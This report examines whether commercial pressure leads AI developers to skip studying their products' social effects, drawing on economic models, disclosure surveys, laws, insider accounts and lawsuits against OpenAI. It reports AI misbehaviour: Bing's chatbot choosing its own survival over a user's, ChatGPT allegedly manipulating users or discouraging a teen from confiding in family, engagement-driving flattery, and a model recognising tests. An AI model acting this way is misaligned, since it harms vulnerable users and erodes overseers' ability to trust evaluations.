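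Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competing for the market from the effect of the harm a company imposes on others. In the model, three laboratories pass through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months when they race and in 69 months under a common rule. Removing the contest first eliminates more than 90% of the resulting difference in catastrophe risk, but this share depends on which cause is removed first, and the average over both orders is 65%. That average falls to 44% if the assumed risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The figures show how the two causes can interact, but they do not measure how much each contributes in the real industry.

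*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a race. Participants played in pairs. Each round, they chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The player in front won a prize, but could lose all their earnings if they had made unsafe choices. The maximum chance of losing them was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

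The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. People's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, which suggests that a careless rival can make people less careful. Those who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was less robust. Everyone had a rival, so the experiment could not show how people would have behaved without one. The risk also fell only on the players, so it did not test how people weigh harm to others.

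In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game and found no common strategy. Some models could state the rules but struggled to keep track of the race, so their choices are poor evidence of how companies would behave.

### How markets can reward caution

Liability is one of several forces that encourage companies to assess their products before release. It makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes, which raises *s* in the two-firm example. Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm without competitors should bear half the harm if consumers gain as much from the product as the firm does. A larger share could lead the firm to hold back a product that does more good than harm, because it does not receive all the benefits. But a share of one half would not be enough to make the two competing firms assess, since it is below two thirds.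 Choi and colleagues likewise conclude that, where firms compete, policymakers would also have to reduce the advantage of being first.

Liability works best when a court can identify the harm and who caused it. A family may manage to connect a particular conversation with an injury, but it is much harder to show that one chatbot made a generation worse at writing. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, so that insurers would enforce minimum safeguards. Insurers would find slow social effects harder to price.

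Bad publicity can make a company act faster than a court can. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot gave some users disturbing answers in long conversations, including one about choosing its own survival over the user's. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to six questions. Lambert told Mims that he preferred Microsoft to a start-up for this kind of public experiment, because Microsoft would deal with problems once the press coverage got bad enough. But at about the same time, Microsoft announced that it was adding the chatbot to Skype and its mobile apps. Publicity led Microsoft to correct a visible fault but did not slow the rollout, and an effect that nobody has noticed may not get similar publicity.

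Business customers can demand reliability before they buy. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. This damages the agency's reputation, so the agency has reason to train the chatbot further or pay the developer for a safer model. In the model, competition leads businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may still spend too little, because it cannot collect the full value of its improvements through its fees.

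Tsoy's model covers faults that more training data can reduce, such as toxic answers and bad advice. A travel agency buying a chatbot cares about these faults, but has little reason to care whether its customers become less able to plan a trip themselves. Businesses are therefore more likely to pay for reliable answers than for research on how chatbots affect people's lives. A school buying a homework tool is an exception, because it is paying for its pupils to learn. But the school does not have a customer's influence over the free chatbot that its pupils use at home.

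Individual users can also benefit from competition. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) identifies conditions under which every user gets nearly the best available service, even though no single provider fully shares users' interests. Each user chooses the provider that serves them best. This is more reassuring for qualities that users can judge, such as whether an answer solves their problem, than for flattery, which people may prefer even when it harms them.

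Regulation can change the decision more directly by requiring every company to assess. In the two-firm example with *s* at one quarter, this rule would leave each firm 7.5 better off, so companies may have a commercial reason to support it. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this may partly explain AI companies' calls for regulation. But the rule has to cover the right activity. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that covers safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up.

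Regulators also need to know what to ask for, and Askell and colleagues warn that badly designed rules can increase risk. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards do not reduce investment in safety, but that very strict ones could drive the developer out of the market. Companies could instead make agreements among themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that they collaborate on safety research. Such cooperation can benefit the public, but antitrust law exists because companies may also cooperate to keep prices high.

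Finally, companies use revenue to pay for research. Tsoy finds that strong competition can reduce total investment in safety by leaving companies with less profit to invest. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving companies more resources can make the race safer when there are few of them, but more dangerous when there are many. Even a profitable company needs a reason to spend money studying its users and to wait for the results.

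### Why the sizes matter

The outcome of the two-firm example depends on how much a firm gains by skipping assessment. The table below keeps the harm figures the same and varies only what a firm earns if it skips assessment while its rival does not.

| Skipping firm's earnings | Rival's earnings | When skipping pays |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | Never |
| 55 | 45 | If the firm bears less than one sixth of the harm |
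| 60 | 40 | If it bears less than one third |
| 70 | 30 | If it bears less than two thirds |
| 80 | 20 | Unless it bears all the harm |

In the top row, customers value assessment enough to make up for the delay, so even a firm that pays for none of the harm will assess. In the bottom row, a firm will assess only if it is liable for all of the harm. Economists can say whether each factor makes assessment more or less likely, but to say which row describes the chatbot market, they would need to know how many customers a developer loses by launching a term later, how many of those customers come back, and how much of the harm the developer eventually pays for.

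Those figures would also differ between products and over time. A three-month delay might have mattered far more in early 2023, when most people had yet to choose a chatbot, than it would for a routine update to a product they already use. Managers must decide before they know what a delay will cost, so their forecasts and internal messages are better evidence of why they released a product than later sales are.

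## What developers' release documents say about social effects

The documents that developers publish with a new model are the easiest place to check whether anyone assessed its social effects, because managers' forecasts and messages rarely become public. Some developers issue a system card or a shorter model card, and others put a few paragraphs in a technical report or a blog post. Customers and policymakers usually rely on these documents instead of testing a model themselves.

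Reuel and colleagues checked what developers published with 186 models for information on seven kinds of social impact. For each kind, at least half the reports contained none.

### How the researchers scored 186 releases

Between July and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues searched developers' websites for system cards, technical reports, blog posts and press releases. They combined everything a developer published at a model's launch into one report, then scored each report from 0 to 3 in each of the seven base-level categories listed by Solaiman and colleagues.

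For bias, a report scored 0 if the developer wrote nothing specific about it, and 1 if the developer said only vaguely that it checks for bias. A report scored 2 if it gave a concrete result, such as a score on a named test, with little explanation of how the developer got it, and 3 if it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the test properly. The rules for environmental impact and financial cost were more lenient. A developer could score 1 just by reporting its chips and training time, because outsiders could use these to estimate both.

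Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. For 390 items, two volunteers scored each item independently. Their scores matched exactly on 85% of these items and were within one point on 96%, so the scores are a fairly reliable description of what the documents contain.

For comparison, the researchers scored 248 sources that appeared after release. Outsiders wrote 211 of these and developers wrote 17. The other 20 came from developers who had tested their own models alongside rivals' models. Developers' evaluations scored 0.77 on average, compared with 2.64 for outsiders' evaluations.

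This gap makes developers look more careless than they are. The researchers gave a developer a zero for every category it left out, but they searched for outside studies one category at a time, so a paper about bias counted only towards bias. Judging from the published figures, developers who reported anything on bias at launch averaged about 2.1. The main difference is how often developers leave out a category. However, the 0.77 seems to include evaluations that developers published after launch, which tend to be more thorough. The launch reports alone average about 0.56.

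| Category | Launch reports with nothing on it | Outside evaluations of individual models |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | 67% | 465 |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs and carbon emissions | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

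Outsiders can make up for some of these omissions. Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it for stereotypes, which is why there are hundreds of independent results on bias. But testing a chatbot does not reveal how much the people who labelled its training data earned. Only 15 of the 186 reports said anything about the labelling work, and the researchers found no outside evaluations of it.

Reuel and colleagues would also have given a zero to a developer who admitted skipping an evaluation, but they found none who did. When a system card has no section on privacy, readers cannot tell whether the developer didn't test for leaks or tested for them and didn't publish the results.

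The researchers also left out society-level effects because these depend on how people use a model, so a developer could score 3 in every category without having studied any users. Their averages cover image generators and models meant for other developers to build on, as well as chatbots. The study is good evidence that developers often fail to report even the tests that are easiest to run before a launch, but only indirect evidence about loneliness or learning.

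### Differences between developers

The table shows average scores for some of the developers in the study. Ai2 and EleutherAI are nonprofits.

| Developer | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | Labour | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | 8 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | 17 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
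| EleutherAI | 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Ai2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| xAI | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These companies compete in much the same market, yet their scores range from 0 to 1.30. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, reported much less than Google, whose parent is an ordinary for-profit company, so legal form doesn't reliably predict what a developer publishes. But the scores are averages over several years, so Meta's detailed reports on its early models still raise its score.

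Universities averaged 0.77 across 8 models, companies 0.56 across 155, nonprofits 0.56 across 12, and government bodies 0.36 across 11, so all the averages except the one for companies are based on few models. Universities scored well mainly because they reported on energy use and on differences in performance between groups and languages. They scored only half as much as companies on bias.

Nonprofits don't report more than companies overall, which suggests that the desire for profit isn't the main reason developers leave things out. Nonprofits report more on the environment (an average of 1.33 against 0.59) and less on sensitive content, such as hate speech (0.50 against 0.97). However, an employee of a for-profit start-up suggested to the researchers that nonprofits evaluate less widely because they have fewer resources. The two groups could therefore have the same overall average because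 companies lack the motive to report more and nonprofits lack the money.

### Whether reporting has declined

The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.50 a year later and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The trend for reporting on bias is less clear. Its average score fell from 1.50 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, then rose to 1.09 a year later.

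The quarterly averages are unstable because each covers only a few models from a changing group of developers. Across all seven categories, the average was 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, when the researchers counted 22 models, and 0.66 in the third, when they counted 11. A few small developers that publish nothing can lower a quarter's average.

Comparing a company's reports with its own earlier ones avoids this problem. Meta reported detailed bias results for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned such tests only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. These companies had already shown that they could do the work, so a lack of methods cannot easily explain the later drop in reporting.

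### What people inside the industry said

To find out why developers leave so much out, the researchers interviewed ten people in the autumn of 2025. Five worked for companies, two for nonprofits, two at universities and one for a civil society group.

A person who designs models at an American company gave the most direct support for the claim that commercial incentives decide, saying that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The remark is about which evaluations companies run, not just which ones they publish. The same person said that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test sensitive content very intensively, but that bias was not a priority and the company played it down because of the political climate.

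Others described companies' concern for their reputation. An employee of a Canadian company said the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies avoided looking bad by reporting nothing. A university researcher said businesses concentrate on toxic output because it fits how they already manage risk, while bias and unequal performance are less likely to embarrass them. Commercial incentives can therefore encourage some kinds of testing.

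Some obstacles had little to do with profit. An evaluator at a French company said that most categories had no meaningful tests and that designing new ones took a lot of time. An employee of a nonprofit said it lacked the staff. Developers who rent computing power may be unable to calculate their emissions, because these depend on the local electricity supply and some suppliers won't tell them where the data centre is.

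Reuel and colleagues conclude that some gaps come from real difficulty and others from a choice of priorities. They attribute the gaps in environmental reporting to priorities, since developers used to do it, and the gaps on privacy and labour to a lack of reliable methods. The second explanation is less convincing for labour. The psychological effects of reading violent text all day may be difficult to measure, but a developer that wants to publish what its data workers earn can ask its contractors.

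The interviews are useful for explanations but not for estimating how common each one is. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, and seven of the ten were in the United States. The interview guide called for showing participants charts of the reporting trends before asking for explanations, which may have encouraged them to talk about neglect. The remark about business metrics came from one unnamed employee of one unnamed company.

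### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Another regular survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on their general openness, using 100 yes-or-no indicators that ranged from the sources of their training data to their protection of whistleblowers. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7 in 2025, not far above the 2023 average of 37.

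Much of that fall may come from a harder test. Of the 100 indicators, only nine stayed the same and 55 were new. The researchers deliberately raised the standard for others. For example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The group of companies also changed, and two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, tied for the lowest score at 14.

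The index also contains evidence that does not depend on its scoring. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report about themselves, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. Anthropic and Mistral took part in 2024 but left the researchers to collect the information in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, which fits the decline Reuel and colleagues found.

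Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. The index has seven indicators on this last subject, under the heading of impact. Six cover who uses the model and in which products, for instance how many people use the company's own services each month or which government contracts it holds. The seventh is whether the company has published an assessment of the model's benefits. A company could satisfy all seven without finding out much about social effects, such as whether its users had become lonelier.

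The index is more informative about incentives. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the project's three years, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. All three sell mainly to other businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that IBM and Writer improved significantly while most companies' scores fell. A company can therefore disclose a great deal and still make money. Business customers may want to know what they are buying, or these companies may have less to lose by disclosing more.

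The best-known developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all scored in the middle of the index. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing result but gain nothing by standing out. The researchers do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects where companies disclose least. They excluded nonprofit and university developers, so the index cannot show whether organisations without a profit motive would do better.

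Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, also finds that developers of the most advanced models rarely publish results on tests of responsible AI, a term that includes fairness and privacy. The report warns that improving one quality can worsen another. Better privacy, for example, can make a model less fair. A developer that publishes one good result may therefore be leaving out how that improvement affected other qualities.

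### What developers publish about use

Release documents cover the period before launch, but developers also publish information about what happens afterwards, which they could use to assess their next model. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, tracks this information. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 organisations and draws on more than 150 documents. The organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the nonprofit Ai2, according to Smith's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

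The report grades progress on four practices: sharing data on use, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents, and sharing feedback from users. The leading organisations made significant progress on sharing data on use and moderate progress on the other three. Other developers made no more than moderate progress on any practice, and only limited progress on reporting incidents. The grades measure improvement since the previous year, so a developer could make significant progress and still publish little.

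The public now knows more than ever about what people use AI for and how it may affect jobs, but it does not know how common harms and serious incidents are or how AI has affected society more widely. This is partly because developers can measure some of these things more easily than others. For example, a company that runs its own chatbot can sort millions of conversations by subject without identifying anyone and learn that many people ask for help with homework, but it can't learn from those conversations whether they passed their exams.

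Some of the gaps in what developers study and disclose also appear in their release documents. Developers have warned that AI may threaten entry-level jobs, but they have not published research on the abuse of workers in their own supply chains. They report child sexual abuse material, but the extent of other kinds of misuse remains unknown. When they ask users for feedback, they prioritize security problems over broader safety questions.

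*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, an earlier report from the same project by Tanjaya and Pratt, lists five obstacles to publishing more. Only one, misaligned incentives, is directly about motives. The others are a lack of standards, difficulties in sharing data, poor infrastructure for sharing it, and the problem of tracking openly available models once other people run them.

### OpenAI's documents on GPT-6 Astra

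Release documents for the newest models can be much more detailed than most of those Reuel and colleagues studied. OpenAI published a system card and a safety overview for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the overview, OpenAI reported that the model handled difficult requests more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and refused fewer harmless requests. The tests included requests for help with fraud or planning a violent attack, and conversations in which the danger became clear only from the context. OpenAI also reported that the model applied age-appropriate limits for users under 18 more consistently.

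Most of this is safety testing. The check on younger users comes closest to assessing a social effect, but it measures only the model's answers, as a test on simulated users does.

Some of the difficult requests came from real conversations with OpenAI's products, and others came from people deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Using real conversations is a modest example of iterative deployment working as OpenAI says it should, with problems from one release becoming tests for the next. But this approach works only for problems that are visible in a conversation, such as a request for help with fraud.

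Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the section on alignment, which covers whether the model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI now warns there that finding no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and advises readers to consider the evidence that the model can sometimes recognise a test. The same caution applies to tests for social effects, since a model may behave well in a short test conversation and differently after months with the same user. Because the revision came after launch, the card's first readers had a less complete account of what the tests could show.

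### What the law makes developers publish

The American model designer said that companies run evaluations when regulation forces them to. If so, it matters which evaluations the law requires. Governments have recently introduced several disclosure rules for developers of advanced models, and most of these rules are about disasters.

The European Union's rules go furthest in covering social effects. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to keep technical documentation on matters such as energy use. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice completed in 2025. Much of the documentation goes only to regulators and to businesses that build on the model, so a developer can comply fully without making its energy measurements public.

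The code also requires developers of the most powerful models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These could include a chatbot damaging the mental health of millions of users. But the developer makes the first judgement about whether such a risk is serious enough to assess. The code calls for publishing only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk.

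Signing the code may affect what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher in their index than other companies, mostly because they published more about topics such as their usage policies. But companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a narrower scope. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new advanced model, a summary of their assessment of those risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A decline in pupils' writing skills across a generation would not qualify, and neither would the suicides of 60 users after separate conversations,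 because they would not be a single incident. Developers must also publish some basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, but they do not have to report how those uses affect people.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These duties too are aimed at severe harm. For a slow change in how people learn or make friends, it is unclear when the 72 hours would begin.

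Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Readers of release documents usually have to take the developer's word for what it tested, and independent auditors could address that weakness. But auditors who check a company against a framework for catastrophic risks have no reason to ask whether it studied anything else.

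Partnership on AI is also concerned that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly have developers share information in private. A regulator who receives a confidential report can act on a dangerous model, but a head teacher deciding whether to allow a chatbot in class will never see the report.

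## What employees, directors and lawsuits have put on record

Developers rarely report in system cards what staff suspected or argued about before a product's release. Most of what the public knows about these doubts and disputes comes from former employees, directors and lawsuits, and it mostly concerns OpenAI. The earliest warnings date from 2020, two years before ChatGPT.

### Replika and the warnings of 2020

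By 2020 OpenAI was letting other companies build products on its language model. One such product was Replika, an app in which people create a chatbot friend. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, said that many users fell in love with their companions. Use of the app boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at it more closely. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, written for The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) used interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to reconstruct what followed.

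Users' dependence on Replika became visible when it started charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, recalled distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions to cope with depression, anxiety and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, was alarmed that people in this state were trusting a model the company had not trained to give therapy. When she tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing and detailed guidance.

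OpenAI therefore had two kinds of evidence. The forum posts were about real people, but only those upset enough to write. Krueger had tested the model rather than its users. Neither was a society-level evaluation, but together they gave OpenAI a good reason to do one.

OpenAI staff argued in memos and on Slack about Replika, a companion app. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let the app use OpenAI's technology. Other employees said that adults should be free to do as they wanted, a view people can sincerely hold without caring about revenue. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, so the company gave up a customer after staff raised concerns. In 2021 OpenAI also prohibited developers from using its tools for "adult content". That rule dealt with sex, but much of the concern had been about dependence, which a companion app can encourage without mentioning sex.

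Krueger later said that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She said this after several families had sued OpenAI, when the earlier warnings could easily seem more conclusive than they had been. But her tests and the staff debate took place in 2020, so hindsight cannot fully explain her claim. She and her colleagues foresaw a type of harm, but nothing in their accounts suggests that they predicted a product with hundreds of millions of users.

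OpenAI did not study how ChatGPT affected users' emotional wellbeing until 2024, when a new, more humanlike voice mode prompted a joint project with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By then, ChatGPT had been public for about a year and a half. One researcher described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find". This account is some of the best evidence for the critics' factual claim because it comes from people who took part in the research and had no obvious reason to make OpenAI look slow.

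In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon allow adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, reversing its 2021 policy. It said it would ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' wellbeing, but it announced the change before they had answered.

### How ChatGPT and Bing came out

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview", a free version that it hoped to learn from. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call it a slapdash demonstration and write that the company was unprepared to sell a consumer product to millions of people. If OpenAI didn't expect a mass audience, that weakens the charge that it knowingly skipped a study of social effects to win a market. But the company did have commercial plans. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, had joined that summer to help develop products that would make money, and he was on the team that released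 it.

The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI was supposed to put the organisation's mission ahead of profit. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in a 2024 podcast that nobody had told the board about ChatGPT in advance and that it learned of the launch on Twitter. If so, the board had no chance to ask beforehand how the launch might affect people. But Toner had her own decision to defend, because she was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Bret Taylor, who later chaired the board, replied that an outside review had found the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

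In early 2023, Turley said, OpenAI hired a company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was "controversial at the time", because researchers who were used to judging demonstrations by how impressive they were did not see why usage mattered. OpenAI was counting how often users returned more than a year before it began to study how the chatbot affected them. This order does not prove neglect, since counting visits is much easier than measuring loneliness, but it does show that the company could pay for research on its users when it had a business reason to.

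Microsoft was more open about using the public as testers. In February 2023, Yusuf Mehdi, its vice president in charge of consumer marketing, told a reporter that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab" and that you have to test it with people, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The Bing chatbot's disturbing answers that month, including a declaration of love to a newspaper columnist, set off another debate among OpenAI staff about how such models might manipulate people.

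Mehdi was right that public use would reveal faults that Microsoft's own tests had missed. But this fault appeared within days in ordinary conversation, so a few hundred paid volunteers talking to the chatbot for several hours would probably have found it too. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations, which did not answer the harder question of whether long, emotional exchanges would change the people having them.

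### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Several people with inside knowledge of OpenAI's decisions testified under oath in spring 2026, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk had filed in 2024 against the company, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, accused them of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. SecurityWeek reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Evidence about product releases was relevant only insofar as it helped show whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose.

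Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, gave the most relevant testimony. She told the jury that she left because the company had shifted its focus from research to products and its safety teams had slowly eroded. She also described an incident, reported by TechCrunch in May 2026, in which a version of GPT-4 went into use in Microsoft's Bing in India before it had been reviewed by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, the internal body that was supposed to examine models before release.

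The India incident shows that a review could fail to stop a launch, which is close to the narrower factual claim. It does not establish why. Microsoft and OpenAI may have been in a hurry, or may have misunderstood who needed to approve what. The review would also have been safety testing, and might not have covered social effects even if it had happened on time.

Campbell's account of the shift towards products is easier to corroborate. Turley, who has a strong incentive to defend the company, describes much the same change when he recalls researchers asking why usage mattered. He and Campbell disagree about whether the change was good.

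Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. This implies that OpenAI depends on investors, but not that investors made it test less. Musk's lawyers tried to undermine Altman's credibility with testimony from former colleagues, including Toner and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Altman said he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

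Musk told the court that a company seeking profit could not be safe, and that people building very advanced AI should not have to produce financial returns. Under cross-examination he acknowledged that his own company, xAI, was for-profit. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, asked him what he knew about OpenAI's safety protocols and its "safety card", an informal name for a system card. Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. He was therefore in a poor position to say what OpenAI had tested. Reuel and colleagues gave xAI's own launch reports a score of zero in every category.

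The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle* reported OpenAI's argument that Musk was trying to slow it down to help xAI. Even if this was true, Musk's motive is little evidence of whether Campbell, a witness for his side, testified accurately. OpenAI's lawyers also had the chance to question her.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The jury made no finding on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or released chatbots too quickly, so the verdict neither endorses OpenAI's safety record nor confirms the testimony its critics cite.

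### The lawsuits over deaths and injuries

Courts may come closer to the question in a second group of cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI over his death by suicide. Raine had signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and began talking to it about suicide in March 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the chatbot sometimes suggested calling a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. By late November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. A year later a court in San Francisco was coordinating 33 suits against the company, according to the small local news site Focal News (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

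Many of the plaintiffs blame the product's design. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, alleges that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced the boy that life was suffering. In two other cases from October 2026, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of manipulation by the chatbot led to psychosis, from which they are now recovering. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy organisation representing all three, accuses OpenAI of treating the public "like guinea pigs" and of sacrificing safety for profit. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported in June 2026 on a suit in which a mother also blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. Other claims are about bad advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT planned how she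 should reduce her medication.

State governments have made the most explicit allegations about testing. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Nebraska, filed separate suits that used the same outside lawyers and contained long identical passages. They allege that OpenAI rushed out one model after another without enough safety testing, even though internal critics had warned it of the dangers, and that it used flattery and imitations of human emotion to increase engagement and make users dependent (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June, and California followed in November.

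The harms the states list include violence, suicide, delusions, poor medical and tax advice, and damage to critical thinking. Damage to critical thinking is the kind of social effect a homework trial would measure. But the states' main charge is that OpenAI misled the public, especially parents, by claiming that its products were safe. A state could win on that charge by showing that the claims were unfounded, without establishing which studies OpenAI failed to do.

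OpenAI has responded differently to different lawsuits. After Raine's parents sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis. In a court filing that November, it argued that Raine had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

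OpenAI's "could not have known" is compatible with Krueger's "foreseen", because OpenAI was referring to one man's plans and Krueger to a general risk to vulnerable users. A company can be unable to predict which user will come to harm and still have good reason to expect that some will. Pre-release studies could have shown OpenAI roughly how often long conversations went wrong, though not that this would happen to Raine.

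Until 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company defends early release as a way of learning from real use, but it did not learn how common distress was among its users because it did not look for it for more than two years. One argument against scanning for distress is that it means reading signs of mental illness in private conversations, but none of the employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries is reported as giving that reason.

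The families' cases were still before the San Francisco court on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Many of them concern GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. If the cases go to trial, lawyers may be able to show a jury internal messages and test results. That could establish a good deal about what OpenAI assessed but may establish less about OpenAI's motives, because under product liability law a jury can find a product defective without deciding what motivated its sellers. If the parties settle out of court, much of the evidence may stay private.

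### The resignations

Employees have also made accusations when they resigned. In 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of its computing power, but Leike said the team had struggled to get enough for its research, according to Lawfare. Leike was criticising OpenAI's commercial priorities, but the neglected work was meant to prevent a catastrophe and had nothing to do with chatbots' effects on loneliness or learning.

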